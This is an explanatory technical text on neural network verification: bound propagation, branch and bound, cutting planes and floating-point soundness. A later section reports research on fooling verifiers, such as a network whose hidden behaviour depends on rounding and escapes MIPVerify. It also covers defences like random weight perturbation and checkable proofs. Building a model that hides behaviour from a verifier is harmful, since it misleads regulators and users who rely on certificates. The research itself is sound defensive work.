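In the two-neuron classifier with ε = 1, both ẑ values range from −2 to 2, and both activations have the coefficient −1. The upper edge of each triangle is z ≤ ẑ/2 + 1, so

```
margin  =  2.5 − z₁ − z₂
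        ≥  2.5 − (ẑ₁/2 + 1) − (ẑ₂/2 + 1)
        =  0.5 − (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/2
        =  0.5 − x₁
        ≥  −0.5
```

The linear program with triangles also gave −0.5, but this calculation needed one backward pass and no solver. CROWN computes the limits l and u in the same way, treating each neuron's ẑ as the output. This backward pass resembles the one that computes gradients during training, so existing software runs it efficiently on graphics processors.

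### Adjustable lower slopes

The triangle has a single upper edge, but any line z = αẑ with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU. The original CROWN sets α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, adjust every α by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the values in the direction that raises the bound. Researchers call this version α-CROWN.

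The two-neuron classifier never uses a lower line, so a second small network is needed. It has the same square of inputs, but both neurons depend on the same sum s = x₁ + x₂, which lies between −2 and 2:

```
ẑ₁ = s              z₁ = max(ẑ₁, 0)
ẑ₂ = s − 0.5        z₂ = max(ẑ₂, 0)

margin = 0.5 + z₁ − z₂
```

Since z₁ is never smaller than z₂, the margin is at least 0.5, and the network is robust. For the bound, z₁ has a positive coefficient and gets the lower line αs. The limits on ẑ₂ are −2.5 and 1.5, so the upper line for z₂ is 0.375s + 0.75. The result is

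```
margin  ≥  −0.25 + (α − 0.375)·s
```

With α = 0 the minimum over the square is −1, and with α = 1 it is −1.5. With α = 0.375, s drops out and the bound rises to −0.25, the same value the linear program gives.

This agreement holds in general. Salman and colleagues showed that choosing the slopes amounts to choosing multipliers for the linear program with triangles. Before any splits, the best slopes therefore give exactly that program's minimum, as long as both methods use the same limits l and u.

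In deeper networks, optimised slopes can give a tighter bound than the linear program. The linear program needs fixed values of l and u, because the problem would not be linear if they could vary. In α-CROWN, the limits of later layers depend on the slopes of earlier ones, so gradient ascent can tighten the triangles as well as the final bound. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the α-CROWN bound started well below that of a linear program built from quickly computed limits, but soon rose above it. A new linear program built from the optimised limits gave an only slightly tighter bound.

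### What happens to the splits

Branch and bound adds a constraint with every split, either ẑ ≥ 0 or ẑ ≤ 0. Plain bound propagation uses this constraint to replace the ReLU with the correct linear piece, but then minimises over the whole ball, including inputs that the split excludes.

The second example shows how this can defeat the search. Once both phases are fixed, nothing is left to relax, yet bound propagation still fails in two of the four cases:

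| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Margin in this case | Minimum over the whole square | True minimum in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| active | inactive | 0.5 + s | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| inactive | active | 1 − s | −1 | no such input |
| inactive | inactive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these bounds alone is incomplete, because it can run out of neurons to split without reaching an answer. Their verifier, Fast-and-Complete, therefore falls back on linear programs, which do enforce the splits, when the number of undecided cases reaches 12,000. If a linear program settles a case, the verifier runs one on the parent case next, since settling the parent removes all the cases below it.

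Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, remove the need for this fallback by giving each split a multiplier β. In the third row of the table, the margin is 1 − x₁ − x₂, whose minimum over the square is −1. The split on neuron 1 requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so for any β ≥ 0 a valid bound is the minimum of

```
1 − x₁ − x₂ + β·(x₁ + x₂)  =  1 − (1 − β)·(x₁ + x₂)
```

With β = 0.5 the minimum is 0, and with β = 1 it is 1, which settles the case. With β = 2 it is −1 again, which is still a valid bound but too weak to settle the case. In the second row, the split requires −s ≤ 0, and a multiplier of 1 raises the bound from −1.5 to the true value of 0.5.

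In a deep network, the backward pass applies each multiplier β when it reaches the layer of the split neuron. It adds β to the coefficient of ẑ if the neuron is inactive and subtracts β if it is active. This takes little extra computation, and gradient ascent adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes.

### When the bound is exact, and why the search stays complete

Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed limits l and u, the best α and β give a bound equal to the minimum of the linear program with triangles and split constraints. A few steps of gradient ascent don't usually reach these values, so in practice the bound may be slightly lower.

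The multipliers can also tighten the limits of other neurons. Suppose the search for the second example splits neuron 1. With the original limits, the linear program still gives −0.25 in both halves, so the search also has to split neuron 2 and solves seven linear programs in total. But if neuron 1 is active, s is at least 0 and ẑ₂ is at least −0.5 rather than −2.5. The upper line for z₂ becomes 0.75s, and the margin is at least 0.5 + 0.25s, which is at least 0.5 for these inputs. If neuron 1 is inactive, ẑ₂ is at most −0.5, so neuron 2 is inactive too and the margin is 0.5. The updated limits therefore prove that the margin is positive in both halves, and the search needs only three bounds in total.

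Wang and colleagues apply this to the layers after a split. Giving each neuron its own slopes and multipliers for this purpose would create too many variables, so all neurons in a layer share one set. The combined problem is no longer concave, so gradient ascent may stop at a poor solution, but every solution still gives a valid bound.

The multipliers make branch and bound complete again. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed phase, the best multipliers give the exact minimum for that case. If no input belongs to the case, the bound can rise without limit. In the third row of the table, the split on neuron 2 adds the constraint 0.5 − s ≤ 0. Using multipliers of β₂ for this constraint and 1 + β₂ for the one on neuron 1 cancels s and leaves a bound of 1 + 0.5β₂, which keeps growing as β₂ increases. This can only happen in an empty case, because the bound cannot exceed the margin of any input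 in the case.

The completeness proof assumes that the verifier finds the best multipliers. A real verifier takes a limited number of gradient steps under a time limit, so it can fail to decide a case that it could decide in theory.

### Three verifiers on the same networks

The first of the new verifiers used a different dual method, Lagrangian decomposition, which Rudy Bunel, Alessandro De Palma and others introduced in 2020. It gives each intermediate value two copies, one for the part of the network that computes it and one for the part that uses it. Multipliers penalise differences between the copies. For fixed multipliers, the problem separates into small pieces that a graphics processor can solve in parallel. The best multipliers give the same bound as the linear program. According to Xu and colleagues, each case typically needs hundreds of iterations.

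Fast-and-Complete followed later in 2020 and β-CROWN in 2021. Wang and colleagues compare all three on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, called Base, Wide and Deep. Each network comes with 100 properties, and checking a property means deciding whether one given rival class can win within a ball around one image. The table shows the mean time and the share of properties solved within an hour. BaBSR is the branching score from 2020, and filtered smart branching (FSB) is the later rule of trying out a split on each of the best candidates.

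| Bounding method and branching rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet (mixed-integer program) | 2,850 s, 32% | 2,418 s, 54% | 2,302 s, 60% |
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s, 64% | 2,871 s, 51% | 2,751 s, 61% |
| Lagrangian decomposition, BaBSR | 808 s, 80% | 506 s, 90% | 266 s, 96% |
| Fast-and-Complete, BaBSR | 695 s, 83% | 496 s, 91% | 106 s, 99% |
| Lagrangian decomposition, FSB | 309 s, 93% | 166 s, 96% | 10.5 s, 100% |
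| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s, 94% | 118 s, 97% | 6.1 s, 100% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s, 97% | 78 s, 98% | 5.7 s, 100% |

The improvement comes from being able to examine more branches. On Base, the mean time divided by the mean number of branches was 2.3 seconds with linear programs, 5.8 milliseconds with Fast-and-Complete and 0.44 milliseconds with β-CROWN. The linear programming verifier examined about 1,000 branches per property and β-CROWN about 510,000, both with the BaBSR rule.

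Wang and colleagues took the other verifiers' times from those verifiers' authors, so hardware may explain some of the smaller differences. Xu and colleagues ran every method on one processor and one graphics card. On the hardest Base properties, Fast-and-Complete took 634 seconds and Lagrangian decomposition took 628. On Deep, Fast-and-Complete was nearly three times as fast.

### Branching instead of tighter relaxations

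Tighter relaxations and faster branching are two ways to close the same gap. At any point in the search, the smallest lower bound among the open cases is a valid bound for the whole ball, so a verifier can stop early and still have a useful result. Wang and colleagues used β-CROWN this way on the networks that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues had used to test OptC2V, their linear program with extra inequalities:

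| Network | Certified by OptC2V | Certified by β-CROWN | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 42.9% (137 s) | 69.9% (102 s) | 84.2% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 52.8% (3,451 s) | 73.5% (95 s) | 91.1% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 43.6% (55 s) | 72.7% (7 s) | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 39.8% (105 s) | 46.3% (6.8 s) | 48.1% |

Wang and colleagues count one layer fewer in the two fully connected networks than Tjandraatmadja and colleagues do. Almost no images remain undecided on the convolutional networks. A gap of 14 to 18 points remains on the fully connected networks, even though Wang and colleagues also used mixed-integer programs there. They spent up to 80 per cent of the time computing some of the limits with these programs before the search began.

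β-CROWN also certified more images than a semidefinite verifier on all seven networks in a second comparison. On one MNIST network trained on attacks, the semidefinite method certified 43.4 per cent of 200 images and needed more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN certified 70.5 per cent in 21 seconds per image. Plain CROWN certified only 1 per cent, so nearly all of that result came from optimising the bounds and branching.

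### Adding cutting planes

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that grew out of this work, combines branching with tighter relaxations through two methods, GCP-CROWN (2022) and BICCOS (2024), which add cutting planes, or cuts, to the relaxation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists both methods among the verifier's components.

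GCP-CROWN treats a cutting plane like a split and gives it a multiplier in the backward pass. The original two-neuron classifier shows the effect. The previous section derived the joint inequality z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ for it. With a multiplier μ between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

```
margin  ≥  2.5 − z₁ − z₂ + μ·(z₁ + z₂ − 1 − x₁)
        ≥  0.5 + μ − x₁
```

where the second step uses the same upper lines as before. With μ = 0 the minimum is −0.5, and with μ = 1 it is 0.5, the true worst-case margin. One cutting plane does the work of the two splits and four further linear programs that branch and bound needed here, without a solver.

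GCP-CROWN takes its cutting planes from a mixed-integer programming solver that runs on the CPU while the graphics processor does the branching. The cutting planes may include the binary variables δ as well as ẑ and z. Because the solver must be able to handle the network, this approach is limited to networks of moderate size.

BICCOS, by Duo Zhou and colleagues, derives cutting planes from the search itself. When the verifier proves that a combination of phases contains no counterexample, one inequality can rule out that combination everywhere. In the second example, no counterexample has neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active, so δ₂ ≤ δ₁ holds for every counterexample. In general, if the settled case has a set A of active neurons and a set I of inactive ones, the inequality is

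```
(sum of δ over A)  −  (sum of δ over I)  ≤  |A| − 1
```

where |A| is the number of neurons in A. It may exclude real inputs with positive margins, which would matter for computing the exact minimum but not for deciding its sign.

An inequality involving 30 neurons excludes very little. BICCOS therefore tries to drop neurons from the combination and checks that the shorter one is still free of counterexamples. Each dropped neuron doubles the number of phase patterns the inequality excludes. BICCOS needs no mixed-integer solver, so it can produce cutting planes for networks that are too large for the solver that supplies GCP-CROWN's.

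### Splitting other activation functions

Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes the function linear on each side, but no split does this for a smooth function such as tanh. GenBaB, which Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published in 2025, extends the search of α,β-CROWN to general non-linear operations. It splits the range of a neuron's input ẑ at a chosen point p, giving one case with ẑ ≤ p and another with ẑ ≥ p, and computes new linear upper and lower bounds on the function in each case.

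For the square function between −1 and 1, the line joining the endpoints is 1 above the curve at zero. After a split at zero, the lines in the two halves are at most 0.25 above the curve. Each further halving divides the error by four again, so a positive margin can eventually be proved, but no fixed number of splits makes the problem linear.

Zero is no longer always the best place to split, so GenBaB computes good split points in advance for many possible ranges and looks them up during the search. It also handles operations with two inputs, such as the products in transformers, and estimates how useful each split would be with a shortened form of bound propagation.

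*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies a similar construction to a network that controls a physical system. It places linear bounds on the system's non-linear equations of motion and includes them in the same backward pass as the network. The search can then split either a neuron or the range of a physical state, and the bounds account for how errors at one time step affect the next.

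### Clipping the input region

Clip-and-Verify (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, uses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed to cut away parts of the input box. On the two-neuron classifier, the backward pass gave a lower bound of 0.5 − x₁ on the margin. Any counterexample must therefore have x₁ ≥ 0.5, so the verifier can clip the square to the strip where x₁ is between 0.5 and 1.

In this strip, ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are at least −0.5 instead of −2, so the upper lines become z ≤ 0.8ẑ + 0.4. A second backward pass gives

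```
margin  ≥  2.5 − 0.8·(ẑ₁ + ẑ₂) − 0.8  =  1.7 − 1.6·x₁  ≥  0.1
```

and proves robustness without any split. Planet tightened the same limits with linear programs, whereas Clip-and-Verify needs only simple operations on a graphics processor and can repeat them for every case in the search.

Split constraints can serve the same purpose. They don't always shrink the box. For example, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 still allows each input its full range from −1 to 1. But Clip-and-Verify can also use the constraints directly to tighten the limits on neurons, so it reduces the number of cases whether the search splits ReLUs or inputs.

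### Learning from conflicts

Branch and bound usually keeps no record of why it discarded a case. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, restores the clause learning that Planet had taken from SAT solvers and combines it with fast bound propagation. It uses bound propagation to check each choice of phases and turns every failure into a clause. In the second example, the empty case gives the clause "neuron 1 is active or neuron 2 is inactive". If the search later makes neuron 2 active, the clause immediately forces neuron 1 to be active too.

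*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* keeps these clauses after a query ends and reuses them in related queries. Finding a robust radius by repeated halving means verifying the same network on many balls with the same centre. If a combination of phases contains no counterexample in a large ball, it contains none in a smaller one, so a query can reuse every clause from queries with larger radii. The method does not reuse clauses from smaller radii, because they may be false in the larger ball.

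Raya Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and searched for the robust radius of 1,000 MNIST images. The mean time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of radii found within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. The method recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but these pruned a case or fixed a phase only about eight times, so a few of them account for the gain.

The gain was larger when they split the input region of a hard query into parts, because every part lies inside the original region and inherits all its clauses. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, the inherited clauses cut the mean time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. The solver answered all 491 queries with the clauses and 489 without them.

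### Looking further ahead before a split

A poor split near the top of the search tree duplicates work in every branch below it. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* therefore proposes spending more time on the first few splits. For each of 10 to 15 candidate neurons, the verifier tries both phases, makes one further split in each, and scores the results. After the first five levels or rounds, it returns to its usual branching rule.

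Marabou scores each split by how many other neurons become stable. If *a* neurons become stable in one half and *b* in the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Nine and one give a score of 0.8, while five and five give 2.3, so the rule prefers splits that make neurons stable in both halves. Trial splits can also show that a neuron is always active in the whole problem, because this is true of any neuron that is active in both halves of a split.

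The largest improvement was on a benchmark of properties defined by neuron activation patterns, where Marabou solved 47 of 235 instances instead of 30. Changing the depth parameter from 5 to 4 or 6 reduced the count to 36. On most of the MNIST networks, the number of instances solved rose or fell by only a few.

α,β-CROWN gained less, because filtered smart branching already looks one split ahead. Across six sets of properties, the deeper version solved two more instances in total. On instances that required branching, it was 15 to 24 per cent faster on average. The extra work pays off only when the search is long. One easy query in Marabou slowed from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, while a hard one fell from 538 to 66.

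### Splitting where the relaxation went wrong

A failed bound also shows where the relaxation was too loose. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, take the input x* that minimises the linear lower bound, which they find without a search by setting each input coordinate to whichever end of its range lowers the bound. If x* is not a real counterexample, they score each neuron by the gap between its upper line and the true ReLU at x*, multiplied by the size of its coefficient in the bound.

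A neuron with a wider range can have a smaller gap at x*. Li and colleagues compare two neurons. The first has limits −2 and 18 and a ẑ of 8 at x*, which gives a gap of 1. The second has limits −4 and 4 and a ẑ of 0, which gives a gap of 2. If their coefficients are equal, the second neuron is the better one to split, even though its range is narrower.

The score excludes neurons with positive coefficients, since α-CROWN can already adjust their lower lines. In tests where the score included them, the search needed far more branches. Using the real network's gradients in place of the coefficients was worse still, and raised the mean on the Deep network from 8 branches to more than 310,000.

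Li and colleagues built the rule into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB. The table gives mean times, with medians in brackets:

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 9.8 s (8.1) | 7.1 s (7.0) | 10.3 s (10.3) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 25.2 s (4.4) | 30.9 s (3.0) | 19.6 s (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 40.7 s (3.9) | 29.4 s (3.6) | 26.1 s (4.4) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 8.5 s (0.6) | 9.6 s (0.6) | 8.4 s (0.7) |

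The new rule has a lower median time than FSB on all four networks, but a lower mean time only on Deep. On the other three, it is faster on typical properties but slower on the few hard ones that take up most of the total time. A better branching rule would help most on these hard properties, so FSB remains the stronger choice for those three networks.

### Splitting several neurons at once

Nearly half the bounds computed in a search tree are negative and so fail to settle the case. After each one, the verifier splits one neuron and tries again, perhaps ten times before it succeeds. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) skip some of these steps in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* by fixing the phases of several neurons at once.

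Their method relies on the bound rising as the search goes deeper. α,β-CROWN does not guarantee this, because a split can force a worse slope than the one used before. But on five networks, Ren and colleagues found that between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of splits did not lower the bound, so finding the depth where it becomes positive is like searching a nearly sorted list.

One version tries depths that double each time and then searches between the last failure and the first success. A second version extrapolates from the bounds it has already computed. If the bound is −4 at the root and −3 after two splits, it has risen by 0.5 per split and should reach zero after eight in total, so the verifier tries eight next. Once the verifier finds the right depth, it still has to examine the opposite phase of every neuron it fixed, to cover all the inputs.

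On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, the doubling version was only about 4 per cent faster than α,β-CROWN on average. Extrapolation reduced the mean time by 17 to 29 per cent, depending on the network, and solved a few more problems. In the worst case, it was 16.7 per cent slower, because it had jumped too far and had to go back.

Even perfect guesses would save only about half the bounds unless they also led to a smaller tree, because the cases that end a branch in a binary tree outnumber all the others by one, and each needs its own bound. The largest saving Ren and colleagues report is 44.7 per cent. They ran their tests on eight-core processors, and the benefit may be smaller on a graphics processor that bounds thousands of cases in one batch.

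## From 2020: rounding errors, false certificates and checkable proofs

The guarantees described so far assume exact real arithmetic. For speed, verifiers and the networks they check use floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a fixed number of digits and rounds almost every result. The developers of early verifiers such as Reluplex knew about the problem and took informal precautions. In 2020 and 2021, two groups showed that a complete verifier could still issue false certificates.

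Most solvers use double precision, which stores numbers to 53 binary digits (about 16 decimal digits), while networks usually run in single precision, which stores 24 (about seven decimal digits). When a computer adds a small number to a much larger one, rounding can discard the small one entirely. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) give the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. In double precision, evaluating this from left to right gives 0, while evaluating 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020.

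### Where the errors arise

Solvers tolerate small violations of the constraints, typically up to about 10⁻⁶, and accept a binary variable that is within about 10⁻⁵ of 0 or 1. This can produce false counterexamples. For example, if u = 10,000, a solver may accept δ = 0.00001 as zero, but the constraint z ≤ uδ still allows z = 0.1. Running the network on the proposed input reveals that the counterexample is false.

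Tolerances can also cause false certificates, which are more dangerous. A lower bound computed from multipliers is valid only if the solver accounts for each variable's remaining coefficient. If the solver treats coefficients below 10⁻⁶ as zero, it ignores terms that could lower the bound. With 1,000 activations that range up to 100, these terms can add up to 0.1, so the true minimum could be −0.05 when the solver reports 0.05.

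The verifier's limits l and u also contain rounding errors. Suppose the largest value of ẑ over the ball is 3 × 10⁻⁸, but rounding gives u = 0. The verifier then treats the neuron as inactive and removes it. If a later weight is 10⁸, the verifier omits a contribution of up to 3 and misses any counterexample that depends on it.

The deployed network also rounds, so even a verifier that made no rounding errors would analyse a slightly different function from the one in use. The network's outputs depend on the order in which the computer adds the terms of each weighted sum, and the weights do not specify that order.

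### A robust network that fails when it runs

A variant of the two-neuron classifier makes this concrete. The hidden neurons are the same as before, but the scores are different:

```
z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)        correct score = 10⁻⁸
z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)        rival score   = z₁ + z₂ − 2
```

With ε = 1, the sum z₁ + z₂ is never above 2, so the worst-case margin is 10⁻⁸ and the network is robust. The table evaluates it at the input (1, 7 × 10⁻⁸), first exactly and then in single precision with the constant −2 added last or first:

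| | Exact | Constant last | Constant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1.00000007 | 1.00000012 | 1.00000012 |
| z₂ | 0.99999993 | 0.99999994 | 0.99999994 |
| Rival score | 0 | 0 | 0.00000006 |
| Margin | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 | −0.00000005 |

Single-precision numbers just above 2 are 0.00000024 apart, so z₁ + z₂ rounds to exactly 2 when the computer adds the two activations first. If it starts from −2 instead, the intermediate results are smaller, so rounding doesn't remove the excess of 0.00000006 and the rival class gets the higher score. A verifier that reports a minimum of 10⁻⁸ is correct for exact arithmetic, but the implementation that starts from −2 misclassifies this input.

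The numbers don't have to look suspiciously small. If another layer multiplies both scores by 10⁷, the exact minimum becomes 0.1 and the margin in the last column becomes about −0.5.

### False certificates from MIPVerify

Both groups tested MIPVerify, the complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched unmodified networks for inputs on which the certificate fails. Their two convolutional classifiers were trained on adversarial examples, and MIPVerify had certified robust accuracies of 94.63 per cent on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 44.73 per cent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

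Rounding errors are most likely to invalidate a certificate when the worst-case margin is barely positive. Jia and Rinard therefore dimmed each test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched near the worst point in its perturbation ball. There, input changes of less than a millionth make the scores fluctuate irregularly. No ReLU changes phase, so the fluctuation comes entirely from accumulated rounding.

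They repeated this for 32 images from each dataset with five standard ways of computing a convolution. A success is an image inside the certified ball that the running network misclassifies:

| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
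| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

In total, 82 of the 320 certificates were false for the implementation in question. The Winograd algorithm, which saves time but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of them. In many of the failed searches, the solver had timed out. These figures do not estimate how often ordinary certificates are false, because Jia and Rinard placed the centres of the balls on the border of robustness.

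Loose relaxations gave some protection against false certificates. The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bound falls below zero well before the true margin does. This protection disappears if an adversary can also choose the weights. CROWN merges the weights of layers whose ReLUs are always active, whereas the running network computes each layer separately. Jia and Rinard built a network for which this difference made CROWN's certificate false under all five implementations.

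Zombori and colleagues also assumed that the adversary designs the network, as might happen if a company submits a network to a regulator for approval. One neuron in their network adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is a large number such as 10¹⁷. Double-precision numbers of that size are 16 apart, so adding 1 to ω leaves it unchanged. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but a solver that adds it earlier gets 0 and leaves out everything that depends on this neuron. All three solvers tested, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, made this error in every test of the basic design.

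Zombori and colleagues then added such a neuron to the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, for which MIPVerify had reported a true error of 4.38 per cent. The altered network gives a different digit whenever one corner pixel is brighter than 0.05. Every ball of radius 0.1 contains such images, so the true error is 100 per cent, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38 per cent.

Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. This did not change the original network's accuracy or its verification results on any test image. In the network with the hidden behaviour, the two huge weights no longer cancel, and their sum is far larger than 1 in size. In about half of cases the sum is negative, which permanently disables the hidden behaviour. In the other half, the behaviour survives but no longer depends on rounding, and MIPVerify detected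 it on 98.3 per cent of the images. Repeating the check with new random changes raises the chance of detection. An authority can also approve the randomly changed network instead of the unchanged one. Zombori and colleagues present this as a defence against their own attack only, and expect that other attacks are possible.

Since 2025, researchers have extended these attacks to verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly. A malicious designer can build a classifier that behaves as certified in most environments but swaps its two classes in a particular one. The variant of the two-neuron classifier above contains the mechanism for this, because the sign of its margin depends on the order of addition. No verifier that analyses the network in exact arithmetic can detect the attack, because the network is robust in exact arithmetic.

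### Thresholds, safe rounding and exact arithmetic

The simplest precaution is to require the minimum to exceed a small threshold, or to verify a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999. This takes no extra computing time but leaves some robust inputs uncertified. Jia and Rinard object that it guarantees nothing unless someone has proved that the errors stay below the threshold. A later layer can also magnify the errors, as in the example above, where a threshold of 0.01 would not have helped.

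With outward rounding, the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which guarantees that each interval still contains the true value. Since any multipliers give a valid bound, the verifier can also take a solver's approximate multipliers and recompute the bound with safe rounding. This takes more arithmetic and gives slightly looser bounds. Jia and Rinard consider it the more practical route to sound and nearly complete verification, though every step that produces the limits l and u needs the same safe rounding.

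Safe rounding can also account for errors in the deployed network's own arithmetic. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million different ways, so checking each one is impractical, but a single error bound covers them all. In single precision, the error of a sum of n products is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the total of their absolute values, or about 0.0005 for 784 inputs and a total of 10. A verifier can widen each neuron's range by this amount, although the extra width grows from layer to layer. The certificate then holds for any order of addition, but not for the Winograd algorithm, which does different calculations, or for hardware with lower precision. Jia and Rinard therefore want sound verifiers to come with a statement of which implementations their results cover.

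Few verifiers offer this guarantee. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The entry for α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, lists ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit floating point and contains no such claim.

A verifier could instead compute with exact fractions, but Jia and Rinard see three obstacles. Exact solvers would probably be too slow, and the verifier would also have to compute every limit exactly. The result would also hold only for a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic, and they know of no deep learning library that provides it.

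Restricting the network's numbers avoids the mismatch. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16, every product of the two is a multiple of 1/256, and so is every sum of these products. As long as the computed sum is off by less than 1/512, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 1/256 removes the error. The verifier and the network then compute exactly the same values, but the designer has to train a network that works with such coarse numbers, and researchers know less about making such networks robust.

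### What a checkable proof contains

A different approach keeps the fast but unreliable verifier and has it produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how to add proof production to Marabou.

Such a proof follows the search tree. At each split, it records which neuron the verifier divided into an active and an inactive case, and the checker confirms that both cases are present. At each leaf, the constraints contradict the assumption that a counterexample exists. By the Farkas lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when multiplying them by some nonnegative numbers and adding the results gives an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −1. The proof for a leaf is the list of these numbers.

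For the original two-neuron classifier with ε = 1, branch and bound ended with three leaves. In the leaf where both neurons are active, a counterexample would need z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2.5. The proof for this leaf has four entries:

| Constraint | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −z₁ − z₂ ≤ −2.5 | a counterexample exists | 1 |
| z₁ − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | neuron 1 is active | 1 |
| z₂ − x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | neuron 2 is active | 1 |
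| x₁ ≤ 1 | the ball | 2 |

After multiplication, the left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to −2.5 + 2 = −0.5. This gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible, so this leaf contains no counterexample.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives a checking procedure with three tests. No multiplier may be negative, all the variables must cancel, and the total on the right-hand side must be below zero. Using fractions, the checker can run these tests without rounding. Gokavarapu also proves that a leaf with d variables never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The leaf above has four variables and uses four non-zero multipliers.

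In the leaf where neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive, adding z₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂, z₂ ≤ 0, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 to the first line of the table also gives 0 ≤ −0.5. In the remaining leaf, neuron 1 is inactive and the verifier has not split neuron 2, so the proof uses a lemma to put an upper limit on z₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 gives ẑ₂ ≤ 2, and a separate rule for ReLUs then gives z₂ ≤ 2. Together with z₁ ≤ 0, this again contradicts z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2.5. The complete proof has two splits, one lemma and three short lists of multipliers.

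Marabou's proofs have the same structure. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes them as containing the network's equations, the limits on every variable, the list of ReLUs, and a tree with lemmas at its nodes and a list of multipliers at each leaf. The multipliers apply to the equations, and the checker uses the limits to bound whatever remains, so small errors in the multipliers do little harm. If the last multiplier in the table were 1.9999 instead of 2, a term of −0.0001x₁ would remain on the left and −0.5001 on the right. Since x₁ is at most 1, the left side cannot fall below −0.0001, and the contradiction still holds.

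### How far the proofs can be trusted

In the tests of *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 77 leaves failed the check because Marabou's multipliers did not lead to a contradiction. Without the check, Marabou would have counted them as settled. The proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which runs before proof production begins, so users still have to trust that step.

The checker needs to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, from 2025, points out that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and itself uses floating-point arithmetic. It recommends functional programming languages, in which one can write a precise checker and prove it correct. The project in Imandra, a language with a built-in theorem prover, produced such a checker for Marabou's proofs. Proving a whole verifier correct would be far harder, because verifiers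 are large programs tuned for speed.

The main drawback of these proofs is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, also from 2025, notes that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. In the searches where β-CROWN examined about 510,000 branches per property, a single proof would take up about six gigabytes if half the branches were leaves and each leaf needed 3,000 multipliers of eight bytes.

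Good lemmas can make proofs much shorter. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an example in which one lemma, that a certain ReLU always outputs zero, holds before any split, so the proof tree has a single node.

An exact proof eliminates errors from the solver's tolerances and the verifier's rounding, but it still describes the network in real arithmetic. The classifier with a worst-case margin of 10⁻⁸ has a valid proof of robustness but still fails when the computer adds the constant first.

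### Hidden counterexamples

Ordinary programming errors can also lead to false certificates, and these errors are hard to find. Running the network on a false counterexample exposes it, but a "robust" verdict covers infinitely many inputs, and only a genuine counterexample can refute it. If attacks find none and other verifiers run out of time, a wrong verdict looks the same as a correct one that the other verifiers couldn't reach.

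For the 2023 annual verification competition, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a set of problems on vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No participant found a counterexample to any of them, and Marabou reported that it had proved every one. The organisers later found Marabou's results unsound and traced them to problems with an external solver.

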